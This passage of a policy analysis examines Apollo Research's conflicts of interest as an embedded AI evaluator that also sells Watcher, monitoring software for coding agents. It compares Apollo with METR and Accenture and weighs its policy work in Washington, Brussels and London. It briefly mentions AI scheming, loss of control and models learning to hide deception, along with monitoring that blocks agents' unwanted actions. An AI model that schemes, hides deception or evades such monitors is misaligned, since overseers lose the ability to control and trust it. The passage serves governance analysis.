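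According to the norms, other ways of paying evaluators may become promising once the field is more mature. For example, a regulator could charge every large developer a fee, then choose and pay the evaluators itself. The AI Office already hires contractors to build its own tests, so this would be a fairly small change for the EU. AISI could do the same only if developers agreed to pay or Parliament made them.

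### Selling a monitor as well as a test

Apollo now sells Watcher, monitoring software for coding agents. At each customer, the security team sets firm limits on what the agents may do, and engineers adjust the rest. According to Apollo Research, one part of the product, Watcher Live, blocks unwanted actions as they happen or steers the agent back to its task. The other, Watcher Analyze, lets the customer review past sessions to find out what went wrong.

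When it announced its conversion to a public benefit corporation, Apollo Research said it would first offer its product to companies at the forefront of developing or using AI agents. Some of those companies make the models that Apollo tests. The November norms, published two months before the announcement, cover grants and investments but not sales of software to a company under evaluation.

Suppose a developer pays Apollo £200,000 to test a model and £2 million a year for Watcher (both figures are invented). Apollo's fee for the test does not depend on the result, as its norms require, but Apollo could still lose the larger contract if its report were harsh. If Apollo were also embedded in that company, it would be assessing its own product, because two of its four claims depend on how well the company monitors its own models.

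Tom's Guide reported that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Apollo could follow that principle by refusing to sell Watcher to any developer it evaluates. This would be expensive, because these developers are among the customers it most wants, but it would be much more convincing than a promise to keep its Watcher and evaluation teams apart.

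Apollo was already advising developers to monitor their models' reasoning in December 2024, more than a year before it announced Watcher, its monitoring product, so Watcher does not explain the advice. But officials who hear it now should ask whether a rule would favour the kind of monitoring that Apollo sells.

### What the conversion changed

In late 2024 Apollo was preparing to leave its fiscal sponsor within months and had just obtained US nonprofit status for the Apollo Research AI Foundation. By January 2026 it had chosen to become a for-profit company instead. It argued that safety research and tools were far behind what the risks required, that catching up would take a much larger organisation, and that a company could grow to that size more easily. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wrote, "We actively intend to build out and shape this market."

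Regulation will strongly affect the size of that market, so when Apollo advises on regulation, it is also advising on its investors' prospects, even if its staff never think of it that way. Investors normally want a company to grow, but some of the most useful safety advice, such as telling a government not to use an AI system for a particular job, earns the company nothing.

There is also a good argument for the conversion. An evaluator with many paying customers can more easily do without any one of them, and it depends less on the opinions of a few wealthy donors. Sales might also let Apollo's leaders spend less time on fundraising. The company paid the nonprofit for the intellectual property it took over, at a price set by an outside valuation firm, so investors did not simply get years of charitable work for free.

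The mission directors offer limited protection because only one is in office, with one of the board's three votes, and Apollo does not describe any power to overrule the other members. Apollo said in January that it was still working on further safeguards. A simple one would be to publish each year how much of its income comes from developers, governments, Watcher and donors, and which of these pay for the governance team.

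METR, by contrast, is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who would profit from a law requiring more audits, though it would still gain work and prominence. It has obtained better publication rights at Anthropic than Apollo is known to have anywhere, so an evaluator does not need to be a company to get access to an AI developer. METR also has a policy role. It won a contract from the European Commission in 2025. Its president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that companies and the government should publish more about AI incidents and safeguards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

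Accenture has the closest commercial ties of the three. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic has also discussed trials with nonprofits in which the nonprofits would use their own money. This would remove one conflict of interest, but only well-funded nonprofits could afford it, and Apollo's history suggests that few evaluators are well funded.

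### Washington, Brussels or London

Apollo is putting more of its policy effort into the United States. In May 2026, it said it would open a Washington office in June because the US government had become much more interested in its work. The office was to focus on what scheming, loss of control and internal deployment mean for national security and for the AI that the government buys. In Senate testimony that Apollo reported on 30 September, Hobbhahn proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide deception.

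Most of the leading developers are American, and a company can avoid much of the EU's AI Act by keeping an internal model away from European staff. US law could apply to that model wherever people used it. The US government is also a large customer of AI companies and could make outside testing a condition of its contracts, which might be quicker than waiting for Congress to regulate the whole industry.

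But the US government may not adopt binding rules. The White House document is voluntary, and Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out at the subcommittee hearing that companies could stop being "morally bound" by it. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, preferred to make developers liable for the harm their products cause, which would not necessarily require anyone to test a model beforehand. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

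The EU already has binding duties but hasn't settled some questions that matter to Apollo, such as how much access external evaluators should get and whether the Act covers internal research on the next model. One person with good technical arguments could plausibly change a sentence in the Commission's guidelines, or in the Code at its next review. In May, Apollo said its governance plans for the rest of 2026 were about automated AI research and its Washington office, and it mentioned the EU only when describing work already done.

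London is a harder choice, because AISI probably needs Apollo's general advice less than it did in 2023. The best opportunity there is the government's plan to explore incident reporting through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ortega has already designed a procedure for incident reporting, and advising on the plan would take one person a few weeks. Work in Brussels requires someone to follow the AI Office for years, and Apollo has so few governance staff that keeping an office in Washington may leave nobody to do it.
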